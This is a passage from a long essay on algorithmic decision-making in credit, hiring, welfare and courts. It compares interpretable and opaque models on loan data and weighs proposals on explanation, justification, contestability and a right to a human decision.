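Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many problems where chance affects the outcome. That is no longer true of credit. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers had pretrained on a large collection of tables, including artificial ones. A lender gives it records of past loans and the new applications, and it makes predictions without further training. The model is opaque, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes itself as the first analysis of how such models work internally.

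The next table compares the AUC of TabPFN-3 with that of CatBoost, the strongest tree method in the study, and logistic regression.

| Loan data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets, full size | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| 750 loans per dataset | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

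TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets, by about 0.05 on average. The gap was about half as large when there were few loans to learn from or when defaults were very rare. Where defaults were rarest, logistic regression did slightly better than CatBoost.

A gap of 0.05 matters to applicants. At the thresholds the researchers used, 46% of the people TabPFN-3 flagged as likely defaulters did default, compared with 38% for logistic regression. If a lender refused everyone flagged, about 54 of every 100 people refused would have repaid with TabPFN-3, and about 62 with logistic regression. The lender could explain its refusals better with logistic regression, the more readable model, but more of those refusals would be unfair in this sense.

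But logistic regression isn't the best readable model available. It assumes that each input has a straight-line effect, and Rudin says there is "a world of difference" between such models and additive ones. Baesens and colleagues didn't test modern additive models, rule lists or optimised small trees. They also reduced any dataset with more than 99 inputs to at most 99 mixtures of those inputs, so even the logistic regression was hard to read on those datasets.

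Other comparisons suggest that additive models would close part of the gap. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive one 0.900. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worst when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, but stay competitive on small datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines were clearly better than linear models at predicting quantities, but only slightly better at sorting cases into two classes. The lender's task is to sort cases into two classes, so switching to curves may not always help much.

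For loans, the performance gap between readable and opaque models ranges from nothing on the FICO data to about 0.05 when a lender chooses logistic regression over the best pretrained model. The gap for a good additive model is probably in between. Rudin's claim that the trade-off is a myth is too strong as a general rule, but the gap is small enough that a lender can't assume it needs an opaque model.

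Tests on fixed datasets may also understate what readable models can do. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding errors in the records and processing them again. Developers can also find some errors by explaining opaque models, as they did with the religion classifier that relied on message headers. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* goes further and concludes that an accurate opaque model with good explanations shows nearly as much as an additive model would have.

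Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Given the current results, the ban would lead to disputes over whether a difference of 0.01 counts as equal. The reporting rule would at least make the lender look for a readable alternative and tell the public how much accuracy it would lose by using one. Neither law would solve the commercial problem that a company can't easily charge per prediction for three rules anyone can copy. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model.

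### Images, text and language models

Nobody can write a useful points formula for the pixels of an X-ray. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate work on images and language, and attributes this to the small role chance plays in those tasks. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, but two borrowers with identical records may behave differently.

Rudin proposes networks that classify images by comparing parts of them with parts of training examples. One such network identifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in its training images. The network weights these similarities and adds them up to make the prediction. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. People can see which parts the network matched, but they may not know why it rated two throats as similar, because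 a deep network still calculates the similarity. Rudin and colleagues accept models people can't read where the model is never wrong, where no reason is needed, or where there is no practical way to build a readable one.

Large language models raise a harder problem, because an employer can ask one both to read a job application and to recommend whether to interview the candidate. Rudin's distinction is a reason to split the task. Checking whether an application mentions a driving licence is almost entirely a matter of reading, but the applicant's performance in the job depends partly on chance. The employer could have the language model extract facts from each application, and could then combine those facts using a short point score. Candidates could check the extracted facts against what they wrote, and anyone could examine the score.

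This works less well if the language model also rates qualities such as clear writing. A candidate who gets 2 out of 5 for clarity can read the formula but can't see how the model arrived at that rating. The employer would have to leave such ratings out, which might make its choices worse, or have a person do the rating.

### Readable models that are too long or unfair

An additive model with FICO's 23 inputs has 23 curves and could also have up to 253 terms for pairs of inputs, too many for most people to follow. Rudin proposes penalising larger models during fitting, as CORELS does. Billa and colleagues likewise limited ordinary decision trees to six levels. Such a tree can have 64 endpoints, a lot for an auditor to examine, but each applicant passes at most six forks. A model can therefore be easy to follow for one person's case but hard to criticise as a whole. Billa and colleagues also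 found that methods designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train.

Readable models can also be unfair. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias in the data. For example, the three-rule list for arrests predicts that a 19-year-old man with one prior offence will be arrested but that a 19-year-old woman with the same record won't be. His lawyer can see this at once and object, which is harder with a secret score.

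Developers can respond using the Rashomon set. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out that models with similar predictions can differ in whether they use protected characteristics such as sex. Rudin and colleagues describe programs that list every good model of a simple type, including one that found the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data. Once someone has chosen a standard of fairness, a court could search such a list for the model that best meets it, or show that an agency had a fairer option that was just as accurate.

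Reading the model won't reveal every injustice, though. The list predicts arrests, and police may arrest people in one neighbourhood for conduct they ignore in another. The rules wouldn't show this, so a defendant's lawyer would need to know how the police collected the data.

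## The view that people need grounds to challenge a decision

Several authors conclude that people need reasons and evidence they can use against a decision, and that explanations often provide neither. A defendant can read all three rules of the arrest list and still be unable to show that its prediction about them is wrong. Similarly, if a lender truthfully tells an applicant that a missed payment lowered their score by 3 points, the applicant knows why the score was 4. They still don't know whether the lender recorded the payment correctly, whether an equally good model would have given them a 6, or whether anyone read the letter from the hospital.

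### From explaining the model to justifying the decision

Some legal scholars had this worry while others were still arguing about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale feared that the search for such a right would at best distract people and at worst encourage a "transparency fallacy". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they described this fallacy as an illusion of remedy. They thought the illusion was more likely because organisations could produce meaningful information about a model's logic more easily than most people believed. They also pointed out that individual rights in privacy law had long put an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. They wanted more attention to other tools, such as impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

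Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, describe a driver who is paralysed in a crash after a wheel comes off their car. The investigator's report covers the forces on the wheel hub and the molecules of the crash barrier. The report is accurate, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car a month earlier. Similarly, Facebook could let users change their recorded sex, location or interests and see how their News Feed changes. Users would learn what affects the feed, but not why Facebook chose to rank posts by engagement.

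Gillis and Simons argue that an organisation is accountable only if it has to justify its choices to someone who can penalise it if the justification is inadequate. The lender would have to defend its target variable, its threshold and its decision to count home moves. They think it should defend these choices mainly to regulators, who have information and powers that a single borrower lacks.

Górski wants borrowers to receive a justification too, and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a lender can formally comply with the law by sending people weights or attributions they can't use. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe the neurons or moods behind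 the ruling. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit bureau's score shouldn't be able to just say that the score decided the application.

In a justification of this kind, the lender would tell the applicant which facts it relied on, why they are relevant to repayment, which legal and contractual provisions apply, and how the score led to the refusal. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already requires this, because people can't use their right to state their view and seek a review without arguments to put forward. Courts generally haven't required this much. Before the CJEU's judgment in the Dun & Bradstreet case, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted general information about how much weight each factor has across all cases.

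Separating the reasons for a decision from the process behind it also makes it easier to give a false justification. Suppose the trees penalise people who apply late at night, and the applicant was rejected because of it. The lender could still cite the missed payment, which sounds more respectable. Górski suggests that language models might one day draft justifications, but warns that they can present false information as fact. To expose a pretext, the applicant would have to find out whether the lender approved other people with a missed payment, or what their own score would be without it.

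### Two ways a refusal can be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what such evidence has to show. They start by distinguishing recourse from contestability. People who seek recourse after being refused a loan accept that the refusal was correct, and want to know what to change so that they get the loan and can repay it. People who contest the refusal say that they would have repaid the loan without changing anything.

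They then define three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

$$d^* = y \qquad\quad d = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \hat d = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here y is 1 if this person would repay. The true chance of repayment for people with data x is p(x), and τ is the chance the lender requires. The lender doesn't know p and isn't certain of x. It has only its model's estimate, p̂, and the data on file, x̃, so the decision it actually makes is d̂.

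Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it is wrong about the person (d̂ differs from d\*) and epistemically contestable if it is wrong about what the data warrant (d̂ differs from d).

Suppose 100 applicants have identical, accurate files, 75 of them would repay, and the lender approves only applicants with a more than 80% chance of repaying. The data warrant refusing all 100, but the refusal misjudges 75 of them. Now suppose 85 would repay, but the model's estimate is 75%, so the lender again refuses everyone. The data warrant approval, so all 100 applicants, including the 15 who would have defaulted, can object that the lender misread their files.

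Both definitions hold the lender to its own aims and threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes end in negotiation, not in court. A lender that wants customers who repay has a reason to reverse its decision when an applicant shows that they would repay.

### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

Many people think that someone can compare an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable and object when the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues looked for such conflicts by training a large decision tree on a standard German dataset of 1,000 loans. They found a refused applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. According to the counterfactual explanation, the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, another explanation method, also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Both results look absurd, since asking for 38 marks more shouldn't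 make anyone a safer borrower.

If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, one of these two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a model that overestimates people with poor prospects. Suppose the lender requires a chance of repayment above 50%, and the model doubles the true chance of anyone below that level. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender correctly refuses. Someone with a true chance of 26% gets 52%, and the lender wrongly approves. The counterfactual has led the refused applicant to a real error, but in the other person's case.

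A conflict with LIME's explanation proves even less about whether a decision was wrong. Suppose the same model's estimate falls from 100% to 0% as the true chance rises from 50% to 100%. Someone with a true chance of 60% then gets an estimate of 80%, and LIME would correctly report that better prospects lower the estimate here, which is clearly a fault in the model. Yet the lender is right to approve everyone with a true chance between 50% and 70%, because their estimates, though wrong, are all above the threshold.

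Anchors, a method from the researchers who developed LIME, looks for a set of conditions that almost always settles the output for similar cases. In the German data, a small tree classified as bad risks all 83 past applicants who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose experienced lenders know that people with enough savings should get such long loans. Ten of the 83 had enough savings, so the tree was wrong about them. A refused applicant without those savings learns only that the tree misjudged other people. An applicant with the savings has a good case, but could have made it knowing only the lenders' rule and the refusal.

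### Three grounds for reversing the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that they think should make a decision-maker reverse a decision. One is disagreement within the Rashomon set, the set of equally good models. A lender can check for it by repeating its development process with different arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and keeping the models that perform well enough. Suppose the lender has five such models, uses model 1, and requires a chance of repayment above 80%. A real check would need many more models.

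| Refused applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 79% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| B | 74% | 45% | 60% | 88% | 95% |

For each applicant, three models point to refusal and two to approval. If the data warrant approval, three of the models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, two are. A model picked at random from these five therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. In general,

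$$\text{chance of error} \;\ge\; \min(\text{share of models that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how far the models disagree about them. The table shows why each model's estimate matters as well as the final figure. Applicant A is close to the threshold on every model. The models disagree so much about applicant B that the lender has hardly any idea how close B is to it, and should probably ask for more information before deciding.

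The formula gives 20% whether one or four of the five models favour the applicant, although the applicant has a much better case with four. It gives zero if all the models agree, even if they all make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a refusal indefensible when equally good models conflict, but a lender could reply that it has to set a cutoff and that some applicants will always be close to it. Applicant B can at least ask why the lender used model 1 and not model 5.

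Wrong input data is the simplest ground for a challenge. If the missed payment was a clerical error, the applicant needs to see the file and run the model again with the correct entry. The correction raises the score from 4 to 8 in the earlier table of tree scores. The lender can't dismiss the new score without casting doubt on the model it used to refuse the loan. Some errors don't change the decision, though. If the lender recorded an income of €40,000 and the applicant earns €42,000, the points formula gives 4.4 with the correct income, which is still below 5.

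The third ground is evidence that the lender overlooked, such as the hospital's letter. Suppose 75% of people with the applicant's file repay, but 88% of those who missed their payment while in hospital do. The refusal is correct given the model's inputs but wrong once the lender considers the letter. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that a lender that uses extra evidence as well as possible would make no more mistakes on average. Strictly, this holds for a threshold of 50%. A lender that requires 80% in effect treats a bad loan as four times as costly as turning away a good customer. For that lender, extra evidence can't raise the expected cost of mistakes, but it can raise their number.

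In practice the lender probably has no statistics on borrowers with hospital letters. The applicant has to persuade someone that the letter makes enough of a difference, and may fail because they argue badly. Some people who would repay the loan can't have any evidence of it now, like someone with hopeless finances who will win the lottery next year.

These checks cost money. The lender would have to train many models and ensure that each is fair, let people test the one it uses, and answer whatever people send in. The testing could also expose business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision is empty without these checks, and that an organisation unable to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. They also argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The CJEU has not gone that far, and has suggested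 that a counterfactual may sometimes be enough.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Huang and Grote see more use for counterfactuals, partly because they require less from them. They consider a decision contestable if the person gets information they can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error that someone should review the case. Freiesleben and colleagues, by contrast, want grounds for overturning the decision itself. The odd result about the 38 marks would plausibly justify a review, even though it doesn't prove that the German applicant deserved the loan.

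Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave aside. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that one counterfactual may be enough for a challenge. But a search for counterfactuals that give useful advice is unlikely to find it, because such searches leave out characteristics people can't change, and these are often the ones discrimination law protects. The exact method described earlier, for example, can leave out age.

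The employer would also have to check combinations of characteristics. A black woman might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but get an interview if she were a white man. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

Models also fail when a generally sound pattern doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that puts Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the prediction would change if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, the counterfactual helps him argue that he is in the other 5%, but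 only because he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected. For simple data errors, Huang and Grote think asking people to check their records is more efficient than hoping a counterfactual will expose the mistake.

They propose that people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The loan applicant could ask what the score would be without the missed payment, then with a different sex or postcode, and the lender could no longer choose which answers to give to suit itself. Without a limit, people could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others.

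A limit on questions makes it important to ask the right ones, and people may not know what those are. Kyle Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore adopt Vredenburgh's idea of expert helpers, who would suggest questions much as a doctor asks a patient with headaches about recent changes in their life. They leave open how much cost is tolerable. They also warn that people who learn how a model works can manipulate their applications, which is easier for those who are already privileged.

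### A proposed right to evidence

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, turns a similar idea into detailed rules. After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and would receive a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each. They wouldn't see the model's internal workings, its training data or other people's information. The organisation would have to run these tests on the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour.

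Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 in a screening system with a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Since an irrelevant change has turned a rejection into a pass, she can appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. She could also appeal if such a change moved her by more than 15 percentile points (or more than 5 if she was close to the threshold), or if at least three changes fitted a known pattern of discrimination.

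People would get full access for decisions about credit, jobs, housing, healthcare and criminal justice. Access would be more limited, or go through a representative, for insurance, education and the removal of online content. For advertising and recommendations, organisations would publish only general statistics. In fraud detection, licensed representatives would run the tests so that fraudsters couldn't use them to learn how to avoid detection.

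Stewart estimates that the testing systems would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying an algorithm. Stewart extrapolates from the $5 to $10 it costs to handle a dispute over an American credit file and the €15 to €50 it costs to answer a GDPR request. These amounts don't cover the publicly funded testing services that Stewart also proposes.

The refused loan applicant could use the 50 queries to show that the false missed payment changed the result. They couldn't test the effect of the hospital's letter, because the model has no input for it. They also couldn't discover that other good models would have approved them, since the queries go only to the lender's model.

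Stewart coded 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 to show that evidence matters more than explanation. Among those with an outcome, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had not. Better explanations made no visible difference. People lost all four cases in which they received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

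Stewart doesn't claim that access to evidence caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding, which Stewart did alone, also has problems. Borderline cases counted as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which comes close to measuring how strong their case was. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another. The figures are compatible with Stewart's argument but add little support.

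### Who has to bring the challenge

All these proposals rely on someone, usually the person harmed by the decision, to notice a possible mistake and act on it. Edwards and Veale's complaint about privacy rights applies here too. Huang and Grote acknowledge that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but individuals have to find the error in a particular decision. Stewart would have organisations run a standard set of tests on request and report the results in plain language, but concedes that most people may still need professional help. Trained staff from civil rights organisations submit the paired applications long used to detect discrimination in American housing.

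Few people seem to use such rights. Stewart reports about 8 million disputes a year over American credit files, a rate of 4% among the 200 million people with credit. Only 2 to 5 of every 1,000 people request personal data under the GDPR. Stewart cites these rates as a sign that testing would be affordable, but they are also a reason to doubt that it would correct many mistakes. Both rates include people who have nothing to complain about, so they don't show how many wrongly refused applicants object, or how many of those succeed. Stewart's court cases don't show this either, since hardly anyone sues over a refused loan.

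The appeal rate can change which system is better. In the earlier comparison between a welfare agency's staff and its software, the staff did slightly better because 35 of the 50 people they wrongly refused won an appeal. If only 4% of the people each wrongly refused had appealed, and all had won, the staff would have left 48 people without the benefit and the software about 19.

Some of the checks don't need a complaint. The lender could show all applicants their data before it decides. It could also compare several models' results for every refusal and send the cases where they disagree to a loan officer. That would help people who would never have appealed, though it wouldn't bring in evidence that only the applicant has.

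### When the standard itself is bad

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision-maker's principles "ethical" whether or not they are morally justified. Suppose the applicant's file is accurate, every good model penalises home moves, and there is no further evidence. The applicant moves often because they can afford only short-term rentals, and thinks it is unfair to hold this against them. None of the three grounds applies, so they have no basis for a challenge within this framework. The same problem arises when past discrimination has shaped the data, because the best prediction from those data may reproduce it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave them to research on fairness.

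Legal standards can block a challenge in the same way. In six cases about online platforms in Stewart's collection, the claimants had been able to examine the algorithms in detail but still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

The demand for justification is more useful here because, as Vredenburgh argued, people who know the lender's reason for counting home moves can dispute the rule itself. A single borrower could hardly prove the rule unfair, since that takes figures on who moves, who defaults and what would happen without it. A regulator could demand those figures, which is why Gillis and Simons want lenders to answer mainly to regulators. They admit that regulators, like central banks, need not be democratic, and cite a warning that such bodies can make abuses look legitimate. If a regulator accepts the lender's reason for penalising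 home moves, applicants who rent may find the rule even harder to change.

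## The view that some decisions should be made by people

Suppose the lender explains the refused applicant's score, uses a formula anyone can read, and lets the applicant check the data and dispute the rule. The applicant might still object that no person considered their case. Some philosophers and lawyers think this objection has force even when the software is right.

### From a French scandal to Article 22

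In 1974 the French press revealed a government project called SAFARI, which would have used social security numbers to link the state's files on its citizens. After an outcry, the government restricted such links and appointed a commission, whose report led to a law on computing and civil liberties in January 1978. CNIL's *Rapport de la Commission nationale de l’Informatique et des Libertés* (1980) reprints the law's first articles.

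Article 2 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Government offices and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Forty years before the GDPR applied, Article 3 gave people a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

In 1995 an EU directive required all member states to protect people from decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) finds that this requirement had little practical effect and that its drafters left little evidence of their reasons. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced it in 2018. France kept its separate rule for courts, which Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018) restated while parliament was revising the 1978 law. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's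 *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* cites similar rights in Council of Europe and African Union conventions, and connects them with concerns about dehumanisation and dignity.

### Treating someone as an object

One argument from dignity starts with Immanuel Kant's rule that people must never treat others merely as means. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, apply it to IMPACT, the system Washington, D.C. used to evaluate teachers. Much of a teacher's score came from students' results in annual tests, and the city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of students came from low-income families, compared with almost a quarter in the richest, so teachers could easily lose points for the effects of poverty.

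Rubel and colleagues hold that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A teacher couldn't reasonably endorse being fired on weak evidence. But this test doesn't require a person to make the decision, since software that measured teaching well might pass it. A head teacher who fired people on a whim would fail it.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), makes a stronger claim, that something is missing even if human experts would agree with all the software's decisions. A person facing life in prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence will do to their life and accepts responsibility for imposing it, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight of the decision. This is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as persons. In Susienka's view,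 software can't give this respect because it doesn't share human vulnerability and can't take moral responsibility. A judge who only reads out the software's answer doesn't give it either.

Susienka thinks automation also harms the people who hand over their decisions. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of them may start to ask whether the law is right. If software imposes the sentence, fewer people have to face that question.

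### Judging someone as an individual

Susienka also objects to being judged by a postcode or by what other people with similar records have done, and writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". That is too strong, because it would make a loan officer's experience with past borrowers useless too. An officer who trusts applicants with steady jobs is also generalising, and may add cruder categories such as accent or dress. Huq points out that software can use detailed information about one person and that people can rely on statistics.

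The complaint is more convincing when the decision-maker is accusing someone of wrongdoing. Suppose 90 of every 100 benefit claimants with a certain spending pattern have hidden some income, and an agency fines all 100. The ten honest claimants are fined too, and their honesty could not have changed the evidence against them. A record of an undeclared wage is different, because it would normally exist only if the claimant had earned the wage. Huq accepts that this difference matters for deterrence, since a fine that people receive whether or not they are honest gives them no reason to be honest. But software could look for the wage record, and an official could rely on the spending pattern, so the argument supports a rule about evidence that would bind both.

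Solove and Matsumi (2024) worry that automated decisions leave out whatever is hard to put into numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. The loan applicant's letter from the hospital is an example. This argument is weaker now that a language model can read the letter, whereas earlier software could read only tables. But someone still has to decide whether illness should excuse a missed payment, and Solove and Matsumi doubt that algorithms can handle the moral and emotional side of such decisions.

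### Someone to listen and answer for the result

Tasioulas (2024) begins *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with two kinds of doctor described by Plato. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries on to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens questions them, explains the illness and prescribes only with their consent. Tasioulas likens the first doctor's training to machine learning, and argues that replacing judges with software would put defendants in the position of the slaves.

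Part of the argument is that the reasons for a decision matter as well as the result. The program Lex Machina reportedly predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. If a court let it decide cases, it might often pick the right winner, but without applying the law. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks results are enough, and would accept an AI judge whose written opinions persuade a panel of experts at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that if those written reasons didn't influence the decision, they are only a rationalisation of it.

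Tasioulas also values having a judge who is answerable for the decision. People who lose a case may still value that someone considered the law, reached a conclusion and took responsibility for it. The developers of an AI judge would be answerable too, but for the system as a whole and to everyone it affects, and none of them would have decided the particular case.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) mentions a Dutch pilot in which language models help judges write criminal verdicts. A judge who has reached a verdict and carefully corrects the draft can still take responsibility for the verdict, but if the judge only skims the draft before signing it, the defendant may get reasons that nobody acted on.

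Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of procedural justice, or what makes a procedure fair. On a utilitarian theory, letting people contest a decision in a hearing is useful because it corrects errors. On other theories, it also respects people's dignity, either as rational agents or as members of a community. If a claimant's income is €1 above the legal limit for a benefit, nothing they say can change the result, so a utilitarian might skip the hearing to save money. On the dignity theories, an official should still listen and reply.

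Huq answers that hearings can be humiliating. In a busy welfare office, a claimant may have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to them and decides within minutes. Like Zerilli and colleagues, Huq also thinks people can be as opaque as software. Tasioulas replies that a human judge could at least live up to the ideal. That is a reason to improve hearings, but it does little for a claimant whose hearing falls short, and it doesn't help people who never get one. Tasioulas reports a backlog of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

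A judge may show mercy by shortening a dying offender's sentence, even though the offender deserves the full term. Huq objects that nobody can have a right to mercy, because it is discretionary. But people can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it, as when a prisoner applies for a pardon. This would require a person with the power to grant mercy after the decision, but not a person to make the original decision.

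### Huq's alternative

Huq's main criticism is that a right to a human decision could cause more mistakes than it corrects. Several studies found that predictions became less accurate when probation officers overruled risk-assessment scores. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. These findings don't prove that the new sentences were worse, since judges might have been responding to real differences between offenders, but Huq doubts that they were.

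The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance. According to Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, an automated background check attributed to her the criminal charges against a Catherine Taylor in Illinois and a Chantel Taylor in Florida. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

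Huq asks readers to imagine an Elizabeth Taylor as well, whom the software rightly refused and who appeals anyway. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claimants, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 30 appeal, and so do 180 of the 900 whom it refused correctly. The reviewer gets 80% of each group right:

| | Appeals | Reviewer approves | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 30 | 24 | 24 fewer |
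| Rightly refused | 180 | 36 | 36 more |

The total rises from 100 errors to 112. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If wrongly denying someone a benefit is twice as bad as wrongly paying one, the appeals did more good than harm, because 2 × 24 is more than 36. The result also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time would correct 27 errors and add only 18.

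Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Statisticians call a model calibrated if its risk estimates match actual rates, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean a system that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets the industry's usual standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. People would be entitled to such a system but not to a correct result every time. Regulators and courts would test and repair the system as a whole.

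Taylor's story partly supports this proposal. ChoicePoint, another company that wrongly attributed the Illinois woman's record to her, already had Taylor's address and Social Security number, but its instant-check product didn't use them. Fixing the product would have protected everyone with a common name, including people who never find a conscientious person to help them. But Taylor found at least ten more companies with false reports about her, and she needed housing before anyone could repair all their systems. She had reason to want both a better system and a person who could correct her file that day.

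### Dislike of the process and dislike of the result

Many people say they want a human to decide. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders prefer a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors. "It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage", a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, examined how people judge the justice of automated decisions. Huq reports that some people thought it unfair in principle for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. But opinions differ by subject. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI.

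People may prefer human decision-makers for reasons unrelated to dignity. They may want more control, believe that experts know things software doesn't, or forgive a person's mistake more easily than a program's. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city then relied on human judgement and found far fewer. Nobody's dignity was at stake in how the city chose where to dig, so the residents must have had other reasons to object.

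To separate dislike of the process from dislike of the result, researchers need to compare people who got the same result in different ways. Suppose they tell 400 volunteers, in four groups of 100, that an officer or a program approved or refused their loan. The volunteers then rate the decision's fairness out of 10:

| | Officer decided | Software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8 | 8 |
| Refused | 5 | 3 |

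With these invented ratings, people would mind the software only when they lost. If the software scored two points lower in both rows, they would seem to object to the process itself. The offenders in Dhami's study come closer to the second pattern, since they would accept more errors to have a human judge. But they were stating a preference, not comparing two sentences they had received.

Ratings like these also can't show what people deserve, because someone may be content with a degrading procedure or offended by a respectful one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. That would weaken any argument for human decisions based only on this preference, but not Susienka's, which concerns what a judge owes a defendant whether or not the defendant minds.

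Software may spare some people embarrassment. Huq notes that some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same about dealing with a program.

### What would make human review real

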